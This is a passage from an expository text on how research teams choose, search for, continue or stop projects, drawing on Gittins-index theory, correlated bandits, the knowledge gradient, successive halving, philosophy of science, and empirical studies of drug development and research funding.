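Gittins's theorem starts from a fixed list of projects, but a research team also spends time looking for new ones. It can read, talk to people or try out half-formed ideas, without knowing in advance what it will find. In *Searching for “Arms”* (2025), Fershtman and Pavan prove that, under certain conditions, searching can have its own index. The team then compares this index with those of its existing projects and does whatever has the highest. An earlier presentation of the work, Fershtman and Pavan's *Searching for Arms* (2019), includes the example of a researcher who divides time between ongoing projects and the search for new ones.

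The search index is again the largest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time, but the calculation has to include what the team would do with whatever it finds. In this calculation, the team searches once and then chooses only between the new projects and further searching, ignoring everything already on its list. It stops when the indexes of all the new projects, and of searching itself, are at or below the search index's starting value.

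Suppose that a search takes one period, yields no reward itself, and always finds a new risky project like the one above, with β still at 0.9. The team would search, try the new project, continue with it if it worked, and otherwise stop. The expected reward is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because the project's rewards arrive one period later. The expected time is 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52, so the search index is 7.2/3.52, or 2.05.

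The team should therefore start with its existing risky project, which has an index of 2.86. If that fails, it should look for another risky project rather than take the sure one, which has an index of 1. Being able to search raises the value of the plan from 15.2 to 22.7. But if the sure project yielded 2.5 per period, the team should take it after the first failure and never search.

Fershtman and Pavan conclude that the decision to search depends on only one thing about the existing projects, the highest index among them. A team whose best project has an index of 1.5 should make the same choice whether it has one such project or fifty. This is surprising because fifty projects may well be worth more to the team than one.

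A team that has chosen to search never needs to go back to its old projects as long as searching stays at least as productive as it was. If searching becomes less productive because the team is running out of ideas, the team may return to its old projects. In the example, once the chance that a search finds anything drops below about 21 percent, the search index falls below 1 and the team goes back to the sure project.

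Getting better at finding mediocre projects may not change the team's decision. If the team's searches also found projects that yielded a certain 1.5 per period, the search index would still be 2.05, because the team would rather search again than work on one of those. An AI system that produces hundreds of passable proposals therefore gives the team no extra reason to search unless some of them score above the search index.

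Besides discounting, Fershtman and Pavan's result requires that each new project belong to a category, such as theoretical or experimental work, that the team can recognize when it finds the project. The projects must also be independent of each other, given their categories. In the basic version, a search takes one whole period, during which the team can't work on anything else, but the result also holds for longer or shorter searches.

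The results of a search can depend on the results of earlier searches, so the team can learn that a field is running out of new projects. But they must not depend on what the team has learned from working on its projects. This condition is hard to meet in research, where a failed experiment often suggests the next idea. If the duplicates project showed that documents from one website caused most of the harm, the team would probably think of a new project about that website, which it would have been much less likely to find by reading.

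## When the value of one project depends on the others

Suppose a team has two projects that depend on the same disputed hypothesis, which has an even chance of being true. Project D is worth 10 if the hypothesis is true, project E is worth 10 if it is false, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Each uses resources worth 4, so its expected net value on its own is 5 − 4 = 1. The team could also run a probe, a quick experiment that uses resources worth 1 and shows whether the hypothesis is true, but has no other value.

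A judge who scores each option by its own payoff puts the probe last, because running it alone loses 1. Weitzman's score also puts it last, giving D and E 2 each and the probe −1. A team that follows these scores tries D first. Half the time D works and the team stops. Otherwise the hypothesis is false, so E is certain to work, and running it gains 10 − 4 = 6. On average the team earns −4 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. If it starts with the probe, it spends 1, learns which project will work, and runs only that one, earning −1 − 4 + 10 = 5.

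The probe is worth running at any cost below 2, because half the time it saves the 4 that the team would have wasted on D. An imperfect probe can also be worth running. If its answer is right with probability q, and the team tries the indicated project first and the other one if that fails, the plan earns 1 + 4q, which is more than 4 when q is above 75 percent.

Better proposals would recover part of the loss. "Run the probe, then run D if the hypothesis is true" is worth −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2, and its Weitzman score is 4. The matching proposal for E scores the same. A judge who reads them separately won't notice that they contain the same probe, so the team may run it twice, but the team still earns 4.5 on average. To earn the full 5, somebody has to see that D and E depend on the same question.

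The Gittins theorem requires projects to be independent, so it doesn't cover such cases. Planning research was an important part of Gittins's motivation, but Glazebrook and Owen (1995), in *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning*, point out that research often has features his framework doesn't allow. Some tasks must come before others, tasks influence one another, the team may have options to stop or invest, and it may be able to succeed without doing every task. Switching costs and changes in the field are also problems for the framework.

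### Projects that test the same hypothesis

Choosing among projects whose values are related is called a correlated bandit problem. In *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, Francetich (2014) studies a case in which exactly one of two projects can succeed. For example, a researcher with a conjecture can look for a proof or for a counterexample. The right project succeeds at a random time and the wrong one never does, so the longer the researcher works on a project without success, the less likely it is to be the right one.

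Suppose the researcher thinks the conjecture is 80 percent likely to be true, and that a proof, if there is one, would take a month to find on average. After t months without a proof, the odds in favor of the conjecture are multiplied by e^−t. They start at 4 to 1 and are even after about six weeks. By then the chance that the counterexample project is the right one has risen from 20 percent to 50 percent, although nobody has worked on it.

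The researcher's next step depends on what the work costs. If it is cheap enough, they should hire an assistant and pursue both projects, and Francetich finds that they should never drop one for the other. If it is expensive and the researcher is impatient, they should give up entirely, because after six weeks of failure the proof looks too doubtful to continue and the counterexample still doesn't look promising enough to start.

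Projects can also succeed or fail together, as the reordering and weighting projects do. Each takes 20 processor hours, has a 50 percent chance of success and is worth 60 hours if it works. Suppose the team has time for both. Running both regardless of the first result is worth 20 hours. Running reordering first, and weighting only if reordering succeeds, is worth 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. If a two-hour test could show whether the shared grading program works, running it first would be worth −2 + 0.5 × 80 = 38, even though the test scores −2 on its own.

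Drug companies face this kind of dependence, and their decisions are unusually easy to observe. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 projects, each a drug aimed at a particular disease, that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works. Trials of two drugs that act on the same biological target in the same way test much the same hypothesis, even if the drugs belong to different companies. Krieger compared how often companies stopped a project in the two quarters after a rival's failure with how often they stopped projects of the same age in the same disease area without such news.

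| What the rival's failed drug had in common | Change in the rate of stopping |
|---|---|
| Disease and mechanism | +109% |
| Mechanism only | +17% |
| Disease only | No clear change |

If rivals' results carried no information, a failure would only reduce competition, and companies should have become more willing to continue. Krieger finds this among drugs for the same disease with different mechanisms, but only where competitors were few. When the mechanism was the same, the bad news outweighed the benefit of losing a rival. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target and cited the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of a similar drug it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

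Krieger tested whether two drugs with the same mechanism might simply fail at about the same time, each in its own trial, without either company learning from the other. Companies were no more likely to stop a project in the three quarters before the rival's announcement. The estimates barely changed when Krieger looked only at projects early in phase II, most of which could not yet have finished their own trials, or left out projects close to the end of a trial. Counting dormant projects as stopped also gave similar results, a check Krieger made in case some companies had used a rival's failure as an excuse to cancel projects that were already dormant.

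So the companies were probably reacting to the news. Krieger doesn't claim to know whether they were right to. Managers could have been overreacting to a vivid failure or following the crowd. But the pattern looks fairly sensible, because companies didn't react to rivals' phase II failures when their own projects were in phase III and had more evidence of their own.

Projects that succeed can inform others too. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, linked drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that companies developed later, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successes. Like the probe, a novel drug therefore has some of its value in other projects, including some that nobody has proposed yet. It is also harder to evaluate than an incremental drug, so a judge who scores it alone could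 underrate it for either reason.

### Work that has to come first

Some projects are worth doing mainly because they make others possible. A study that Krieger cites found that only 16 percent of phase II drug projects end in approval, but a drug must pass through phase II to reach phase III. If each project leads to just one other, a judge can score the whole chain as one project with several stages, as in the earlier example of a study with a pilot.

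The scoring gets harder when several projects need the same groundwork. Suppose that collecting the data for the preference project takes 12 processor hours, and that a second project, with a 50 percent chance of success, needs the same data. If each project takes another 20 hours and a success is worth 60, the proposals score as follows:

- The data alone: −12.
- The data and the preference project: −12 + 24 − 20 = −8.
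- The data and the second project: −12 + 30 − 20 = −2.
- The data and both projects: −12 + 4 + 10 = 2.

A judge who reads the proposals one at a time will reject all of them. The team should do all three.

Index policies can handle some of these dependencies. If each task has at most one direct prerequisite, the tasks form trees, and the team can treat each tree as one large project. *Index Policies for Stochastic Search in a Forest* covers this structure and applies it to managing research and development. But suppose a project needs both the preference data and the grading program, and each of these also leads to other projects. The project then belongs to two trees, and the team can't value either tree without knowing its plans for the other.

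### The cost of changing projects

Switching costs make it matter which project the team worked on last. If two projects are otherwise identical, the team should prefer the one it is already working on.

The natural fix is to use the pair of scores mentioned earlier, one for continuing a project and one for switching to it. In Niño-Mora's version, described in *Computing an Index Policy for Bandits with Switching Penalties*, the score for continuing is the ordinary Gittins index. The score for switching subtracts the startup cost from the expected reward and adds any startup delay to the expected time.

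The risky project from earlier pays 4 per period forever with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, its index is 8/2.8 = 2.86. If it costs 2 to start, its switching score is (8 − 2)/2.8 = 2.14. A team earning a sure 2.5 per period should therefore stay where it is, although it should switch if switching were free.

Even two scores are not always enough. Suppose the sure project pays 2.1 and would also cost 2 to restart. Under the rule, the team switches, because 2.14 is more than 2.1. But staying is worth 21, while switching is worth only 6 + 0.8 × 0.9 × (21 − 2) = 19.7, because the team will probably have to pay to come back. It should switch only if the sure project pays less than about 1.63, or less than 2.14 if restarting that project were free. So the right threshold for trying the risky project depends on the cost of restarting the sure one. Niño-Mora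 reports that Banks and Sundaram gave a general proof in 1994 that policies with a continuing score and a switching score are not always optimal when switching costs money.

Researchers seem to be at a substantial disadvantage when they switch topics. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025, measured how far new work departs from its authors' earlier work and found that its impact falls the further they move. But researchers choose when to move, and their reasons may affect the results. Some may move because their field has run out of ideas, and they might have written a weak paper wherever they went next, which would exaggerate the penalty. The penalty would look too small if researchers moved only for exceptionally good ideas. The study also found a penalty when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, pulled researchers into new areas, so a lack of ideas in their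 old fields is less likely to explain all of it. However, researchers still chose whether to respond to those events.

Citations are also hard to interpret, because researchers new to a field may get less credit for equally good work. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of the working paper, also suggests that the rewards of pivoting may arrive at a different time, or that journals' preferences may have changed.

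*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty among people applying to PhD programs in a new discipline, who had not yet built up much expertise or reputation to lose. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline, which suggests that much of it came from evaluators' doubts. Those doubts may have been justified. Applicants who got in anyway were less likely to graduate than their classmates and no more likely to have exceptional publications or citations. If evaluators had only been prejudiced, these students would have cleared a higher bar, and you might expect them to do better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some may have left for good jobs, but it suggests that people who move face real difficulties as well as bias.

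### Fields that move while a project waits

While a research project waits, somebody else may publish the result, or a new method may make the project easy. A *restless bandit* is a problem in which projects can change while nobody on the team is working on them.

Suppose one project is worth 6 whenever the team does it, and another is worth 5 now but nothing later, because a rival is about to publish. Each takes one period, and value gained in the second period is discounted by a factor of 0.9. A team that starts with the more valuable project gets only 6, while one that starts with the urgent project gets 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4.

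Restless bandits are much harder to solve than Gittins's problem. Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index for a Class of Multiarmed Bandits*, call them almost certainly intractable and cite a proof that they are PSPACE-hard, which means that a fast general method for them would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. They also describe a popular approximation by Peter Whittle. If the team had to pay a fixed price for each period of work, a project's Whittle index would be the price at which working on it now and leaving it alone were equally good. Some projects have no such index, because they can be worth working on at one price but not at a lower one.

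In the example, the Whittle indexes are 6 and 5, so the rule still puts the urgent project second and loses it. The rule makes this mistake because it assumes that the team's time is worth the same in every period. If the team had a long queue of other projects worth 5.5 each, letting the urgent one go would be correct. With only two projects, the second period is worth far less unless the team saves a project for it. Glazebrook and Minty cite a proof that Whittle's rule approaches the optimum under certain conditions as problems get large, but a small research team can't rely on that result.

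Machine learning went through a change of this kind after 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet showed how well deep neural networks could work. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in the preceding decade. Each year, they scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by how closely the titles and abstracts of the new papers resembled those of the researcher's earlier papers at these conferences. They measured impact by the papers' citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year.

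Before 2013, persistence had no clear relationship with impact. Afterwards, a 10-point increase in persistence was associated with a citation rank about 2 percentile points lower, after adjusting for the researcher's collaborators and previous impact, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year at these conferences. Previously successful researchers were slower to change.

Bao and colleagues compare each researcher with the same person in other years, so differences in talent that last a whole career can't explain the result, but differences from year to year might. A researcher may leave an old topic in the year when they have a good idea for a new one, and would then get more citations partly because of the idea. The analysis of impact also covers only papers that these conferences accepted. If the most persistent researchers increasingly had their papers rejected, persistence could reduce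 impact more than the analysis shows. Bao and colleagues tested for this kind of dropout and for the popularity of topics, and report that their conclusions held.

These results are compatible with the pivot penalty. The penalty is an average over many fields, most of which were not in upheaval, and a statistician who took up neural networks but kept publishing at NeurIPS made a smaller move than one who took up biology. A team has to weigh the disadvantages of moving against those of staying, and the disadvantages of staying depend on what everyone else in the field is doing.

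### How well adjusted scores do

A score that isn't always optimal may still be good enough. Niño-Mora tested the two-score rule on a wide range of problems with two or three projects and found it close to optimal, and substantially better than using the Gittins index and ignoring switching costs. Glazebrook and Owen report that adjusted Gittins indexes performed very well on three classes of research-planning models with precedence and influence between tasks. But Niño-Mora's projects are independent except that they share the team's time, so his tests don't show how well the rule works when projects share hypotheses.

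Weitzman's boxes are a better test, because their contents can be related. In *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations*, Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2021) explain that opening one box then also provides information about the others, so Weitzman's original rule is no longer optimal. A good plan has to balance finding a good box quickly against learning quickly what the closed boxes are likely to contain. They prove that finding such a plan is roughly as hard as finding the cheapest series of tests to identify which of many equally likely hypotheses is true, a problem similar to Twenty Questions.

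One simple repair is to recalculate every closed box's score after each opening, using everything the open boxes have revealed. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, study a version of the problem in which the searcher tries to minimize total cost. They prove that the rule's expected cost is at most 5.828 times that of the best plan that fixes the order of the boxes in advance. If the searcher updates only on the fact that the search hasn't ended yet, the factor falls to 4.428. The best previous guarantee was 9.22. These are worst-case limits, and the rule may usually do much better.

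But a plan with a fixed order can't make use of a probe, because a probe helps only if its result can change the order. Suppose there are 100 rival hypotheses, all equally likely, with one project for each. Only the project for the true hypothesis will work, and the team has to find it. Each project still costs 4, and a probe that identifies the true hypothesis still costs 1. A team following the recalculated rule never runs the probe, because the probe can't itself be the project that works. The team tries projects one after another and needs 50.5 attempts on average, at a cost of 202. A team that runs the probe first spends 5. The guarantee still holds, because the best fixed order also costs 202 on average.

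### Scores that use a joint belief

To give the probe a high score, a judge has to count what it would do for the other choices. The *knowledge gradient* does this. Let V be the expected value of the best choice on the team's current beliefs. The knowledge gradient of an option is

E[V after trying the option] − V now.

*A sequential transit network design algorithm with optimal learning under correlated beliefs* (2023), which applies the idea to public transport, sets out this formula. The team then picks the option with the highest number. If trying an option also pays something, as D and E do, the team should add that payoff. V now is the same for every option, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking:

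| First step | Expected payoff now | Expected value of the best next project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 4 |

After the probe, the team always has a project worth 6. After D, it has one only if D failed, which happens half the time. The probe now ranks first, and each total equals what the team would earn from that plan.

The usual version of the method gives every option an estimated value and also records how the errors in those estimates are related. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) explains that measuring one option then updates the team's beliefs about the others. Suppose a team has two projects that it expects to be worth 10 hours each, with a standard deviation of 20, and a third that is certain to be worth 10. It can run a test that reveals the first project's value exactly. If the two uncertain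 projects are unrelated, the test raises the expected value of the team's best choice by 8 hours. If every hour the first gains is an hour the second loses, the same test of the same project raises it by 16, because a low value for the first project means a high value for the second.

Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier extended the knowledge gradient to problems in which the team earns rewards while it learns. In their experiments, it was competitive with the best-known approximation to the optimal policy on the standard bandit problem, and outperformed many other methods when options were related. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) presents the knowledge gradient to laboratory scientists as a way to choose experiments, and says it is easy to compute in a spreadsheet if beliefs about the options are independent.

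The method looks only one step ahead, which can be a serious weakness. Suppose the probe came in two halves that cost 0.5 each and revealed nothing until the team had done both. The first half would score −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, far below D's 4, so the team would never start the probe unless somebody proposed the two halves as a single experiment.

A joint belief also takes more work to write down, because any two projects might be related. A team can reduce the work by describing projects by a few shared features, such as the dataset or the program they depend on. *The Knowledge Gradient Policy Using A Sparse Additive Belief Model* (2015) reviews a version in which a project's value is a weighted sum of known features. With five features, the team has to track only 10 relationships between weights, and whatever it learns about a feature's weight applies to every project with that feature.

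Separability across candidates fails in all these cases. The team can still rank its options and take the top one, but it can't compute each score without looking at the rest of the list. Removing E from the list lowers the probe's score from 5 to 2, although the probe itself is the same. A stranger who hasn't lived through the project or carried out the experiments could calculate the same scores from a complete written account of how the projects are related.

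Independent scoring still works between unrelated groups of projects, as long as the best way to proceed within a group doesn't depend on what is outside it. D, E and the probe form such a group. Whatever else the team could do, if it works on this group, it should start with the probe, so it can rank the whole group against unrelated projects using a single Weitzman score of 5. Somebody still has to notice which proposals belong together, and comparing them two at a time may not be enough. With 100 rival hypotheses and a prize of 10, each project has an expected loss of 3.9, and no two proposals are worth funding together, even if one is the probe, but all 101 together are worth 5.

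## Deciding whether to persist or stop

Once the first results are in, a team has to make a *continuation decision* about whether to carry on with the project or stop it. The team could turn this into a procedure by setting a criterion in advance, collecting results, scoring the project again, and carrying on only if the new score meets the criterion.

The half-finished duplicates project has a crude score of 60p − 10, where p is its chance of success, and the weighting project scores 10. The team should therefore stop the duplicates project if p is below one in three. Agreeing on this threshold beforehand makes the team less likely to decide what counts as promising only after seeing the results.

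Estimating p from the results is harder. Suppose the team agreed to stop after two flat runs. The researcher who remembers the overnight crash would object that the second run may have read the uncleaned text, in which case only one run tested the idea. The team could have required logs showing that both runs loaded the cleaned text, but only if it had foreseen that problem, and experiments can go wrong in more ways than anyone will list. Someone still has to judge whether a bad result is evidence against the idea or only reflects a flaw in the test.

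### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos considered the same difficulty in whole fields of research. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he argued that scientists are often right to keep working on a theory after it fails a test. He described a research programme as having a hard core of assumptions that its members have agreed to keep, surrounded by a protective belt of secondary assumptions about things like instruments and samples. When a prediction fails, the members change the belt. In the duplicates project, "duplicates do harm" would be in the core and "the removal program works" would be in the belt.

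A single failure can't settle much under these rules, so Lakatos judged a programme by the whole series of changes its members make. It is *progressive* if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away known results. The team's project is progressive if the team blames its flat runs on the removal program, predicts that the program misses documents that differ only in punctuation, and then finds thousands of such documents. The project is degenerating if the team blames the size of the model after one flat run and the choice of test after the next, and never predicts anything.

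Lakatos knew that a programme can look hopeless for a long time and then recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades purifying them, but the figure stayed the same. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, who had begun as a believer, had concluded that the idea was an illusion. In the twentieth century, scientists discovered that the samples had been impure in a way nobody in 1860 had imagined, because chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which ordinary chemical purification cannot separate.

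Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, thought that cases like this left the theory with no practical content. In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), he argued that if a degenerating programme can recover, calling it degenerating gives a scientist no reason to abandon it unless there is a time limit. But any limit would be arbitrary, because someone who was right to wait ten years could usually make the same case for waiting one more. Without a limit, the theory's standards allow the scientist either to continue or to stop.

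Lakatos conceded much of this in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971). He said his standards were for judging a programme's record so far, not for deciding what to work on next. He thought scientists could stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they admitted that its record was poor. But he also thought journals should refuse to publish their papers and foundations should refuse to fund them.

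Lakatos had one rule for the people inside a programme, who may follow their hunches, and another for outside funders, who should go by the public record. Feyerabend also objected to this, arguing that if the scientist is being reasonable, the same standards can't show that the foundation should cut off the money. The philosopher Alan Musgrave later suggested that a scientific community could put most of its resources into progressive programmes and still let a few people pursue the others. No time limit is necessary, because a programme's share can shrink gradually. That works for a large field, but three researchers with one processor can't keep many struggling projects going by giving each a small share of its time.

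### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

The arguments above tend to treat accepting a theory and pursuing it as one decision. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most, and the most important, problems, after subtracting the ones it has created. But they can reasonably pursue the theory that is making the fastest progress, even if it has solved far fewer problems. In the early seventeenth century, for example, Galileo's physics explained much less than Aristotle's but was progressing quickly.

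Suppose one theory has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while its rival has solved 10 and solves five more each year. A scientist can accept the first and work on the second without inconsistency, even though the rival will take more than 22 years to catch up.

This helps a team decide whether to continue, because they can stop believing in a hypothesis without having to stop the project. With a 20 percent chance of success, the three researchers should expect the duplicates project to fail and say so if asked. But if only one hour of work remained, the project would score 12 − 1 = 11, and they should finish it before starting on weighting.

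Laudan's rule is less useful for very young projects. A rate of progress calculated from two or three results is mostly noise, and a team that spends its first year building equipment has a rate of zero. The rule therefore favors projects whose easy problems come first.

### Successive halving

Machine learning engineers often have to choose among hundreds of settings for training a model, and they don't have enough compute to try each one in full. They can usually compare early results directly, and these take little compute to get. One widely used method, *successive halving*, gives every candidate a short trial, drops the worse half, and gives the rest a longer trial. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) adapted it to choosing training settings.

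Suppose a team has 16 projects and 64 GPU-days, meaning 64 days of work by one graphics processor. Halving 16 projects down to one takes four rounds. The algorithm is:

1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds, which gives each round 16 days.
2. In each round, divide the round's days equally among the projects that are left.
3. Rank those projects by their latest results and drop the worse half.
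4. Repeat until one project is left.

| Round | Projects | Extra days each | Days each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

With halving, the two finalists get 15 days each, compared with the 4 days every project would have had if the team had split the time equally.

According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), successive halving has beaten more sophisticated methods that test every setting at full length. But it works well only if rankings after short and long trials are highly correlated. Suppose the first day's results and the projects' final values follow a joint bell curve. The best of the 16 projects then survives the first cut about 94 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.7, and about 70 percent of the time if it is 0.3. A random cut would keep it 50 percent of the time.

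*Hyperband* (2016) gives a formula for the budget that successive halving needs, which also depends on how quickly results settle. When they settle quickly, the budget grows roughly with the number of candidates plus the length of one full trial. When they settle very slowly, it grows with the number of candidates times that length, so the team saves almost nothing by starting with short trials. For 1,000 candidates and a full trial of 100 steps, the budget is about 1,100 steps in the first case and 100,000 in the second, ignoring constant factors.

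Halving can cut good projects that start slowly. If a project's results look terrible for three days and excellent on the fourth, halving cuts it after the first day, while equal shares would run it long enough to show how good it is. But equal shares would miss any slower project, such as one that needs five days to show its promise, and halving at least gives that project a chance. If its early results look average, it will survive the first two cuts about a quarter of the time and then get the days it needs.

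A team that doesn't know how slow its projects are can hedge. The Hyperband method, as *Iterative Deepening Hyperband* (2023) explains, runs successive halving several times, each time with the same budget but a different number of candidates. If the team started with only 4 projects, each would get 8 days before the first cut and the two finalists would get 16 more days each, but the other 12 projects would go untested.

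Someone could run this algorithm from a table of results alone, without knowing the history of the projects, so it works well when early results are easy to get, comparable between candidates, and reasonably predictive of later ones. Trial runs of the same model with different settings usually meet the first two conditions. Research projects often don't, because a day's work on duplicates and a day's work on preferences don't produce numbers on the same scale.

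The algorithm also doesn't check whether any project is good enough, so even if all 16 are hopeless, two of them still get 15 days each. A project it drops never returns, whereas under Gittins's rule an abandoned project keeps its place in the ranking.

### Why failing drug projects continue

The people who decide whether a project continues usually have something to lose by stopping it. In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) discuss "quick-kill" strategies, in which a drug company tries to end weak projects before the expensive late trials. They accept that companies need better early tests, but think the main obstacles are behaviour, culture and organization. Staff move projects to the next stage because companies set targets for doing so.

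Peck and colleagues want companies to abandon such targets or make them depend on quality, and to reward good decisions rather than good outcomes. They also suggest presenting a termination as a gain for the company's other projects, and telling staff how their early decisions turned out. *Sunk‐Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, written for chemists, similarly argues that scientific optimism makes people continue projects with little chance of success.

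Peck and colleagues' article is a two-page commentary, but some data fits it. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared 235 cancer drugs from established companies and from young companies that had never brought a drug to market. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I trials into phase II, but their drugs then did much worse. The pattern was stronger among young companies with plenty of cash. A company with only one drug has no other project to switch to, so some of this persistence may have been sensible for its owners, but Guedj and Scharfstein think much of it came from managers protecting their only product.

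All this suggests giving the decision to someone with no stake in the project. The case against this is that many good drugs looked bad early on. *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, a Chinese commentary on the article (reposted on a virology forum by ipsvirus, 2015), points out that the first statin didn't work in its first animal model and that Prozac failed its first phase II trial. It argues that people talk about killing the losers as if losers were easy to recognize. These examples are hand-picked successes, and nobody lists the drugs that failed their first tests and went on to fail the rest. But they show that a strict early rule would sometimes stop a very valuable drug.

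Insiders tend to be biased, but that may be easier to correct than outsiders' usual lack of information. Suppose half of a company's stalled projects have a 50 percent chance of success and the other half have a 10 percent chance, and that a project should be stopped if its chance is below one in three. As before, a success is worth 60 hours. An outsider who can't tell the projects apart estimates a 30 percent chance for each and stops them all. The insiders can tell them apart but add 25 percentage points to every estimate, so they report 75 and 35 percent and continue them all. Compared with stopping everything, this loses an average of 2 hours per project. If the outsider subtracts 25 points from the insiders' estimates, the company continues only the better half and gains an average of 5 hours per project. This correction fails if the insiders learn about it and start adding 50 points.

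### Giving up on good ideas

Researchers also abandon projects that would have succeeded, which is harder to study because abandoned projects leave few records. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) examines 16,000 proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body that develops technical standards for the internet and keeps every version of every proposal. Proposers could revise a proposal, publish it once the community broadly agreed, or give up. Only 24 percent of the proposals were published.

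Nobody can observe whether an abandoned proposal was good, so Ganglmair and colleagues used a model of how authors learn. They estimated that 60 percent of the proposals were good enough to publish and that their authors abandoned about two-thirds of those. In the model, a good proposal has a 17 percent chance of a breakthrough with each revision, and a bad one has none.

On these figures, authors who always quit after two revisions without a breakthrough would lose 69 percent of the good ideas, but quitting could still be reasonable. A proposal at that point has about an even chance of being good, but the next revision has less than a 9 percent chance of producing the breakthrough, and most standards bring their authors only a modest benefit. When Ganglmair and colleagues simulated authors with the wrong expectations, overconfidence hurt them more than pessimism did. That result might reverse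 in a field where a rare success is worth hundreds of times the resources spent on an attempt.

More experienced teams learned faster whether their proposals were good, which suggests that judgment from earlier projects helps teams decide whether to persist or stop. Teams whose proposals attracted more discussion on the organization's mailing lists also learned faster. This suggests that outsiders' comments help too, although people may simply have written more about proposals that were already close to agreement.

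### Managers who can overrule the reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government, gives these decisions to programme directors, who are partway between insiders and outsiders. They are technical experts who serve for three years. Each designs a funding programme, chooses its projects and manages them, but doesn't run the experiments.

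Expert outside reviewers score every full proposal, so comparing their scores with the directors' choices shows how often the two groups disagree. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined proposals from 2009 to 2015. Reviewers had scored most of these from 1 to 5 for impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. About half of the projects the directors chose had low scores. The directors tended to prefer proposals that reviewers called "creative" and proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

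The low-scoring projects did as well on average as the others on short-term measures. If the scores had been informative and the directors had picked low-scoring projects at random, those projects should have done worse. So either the scores were weak predictors of short-term results, or the directors recognized something that made up for the low scores. Without results for the proposals they rejected, it is hard to tell which. The measures also leave out whether a technology eventually transforms the energy system, which ARPA-E cares about most.

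The directors stay involved after projects are funded. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that directors can quickly end a project that isn't progressing. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used ARPA–E's internal data to study how staff abandon, shrink or extend projects. They found that staff change projects often, mostly by altering the timeline, and react more to poor performance than to strong performance.

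Projects that staff had shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The directors may have correctly identified the weak projects, but losing money halfway through could also have made the projects less productive. Either way, the directors had options besides continuing or stopping a project. A team could likewise give the duplicates project three more hours to check the removal program, then decide whether to spend the other seven.

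Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this way of managing research suits technologies at the start of an S-curve, where progress is slow at first and then speeds up. Successive halving would be likely to cut projects of this kind.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

Another approach is to let researchers make almost all the continuation decisions themselves and review them rarely. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied this in *Incentives and Creativity*. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports scientists for five years rather than funding particular projects. Its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists who aren't renewed get money to wind down their laboratories. A typical NIH grant pays for a specific project over a shorter period, and a scientist whose project fails will have trouble renewing the grant.

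A study compared 73 scientists who joined the HHMI programme in 1993–1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. After adjusting for their earlier records, it estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers they published by 39 percent and the number among the top 1 percent most cited by 96 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. More hits and more flops are what you would expect if these scientists took more risks and kept going for longer.

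HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so it may have spotted promise that their earlier records didn't show. It also gave them more generous funding, which could account for some of the extra papers. If the effect is real, it supports relying on the judgment of the people doing the research. Outsiders still decide whether to renew funding, but they review five years of work at once, which gives a slow project time to produce something.

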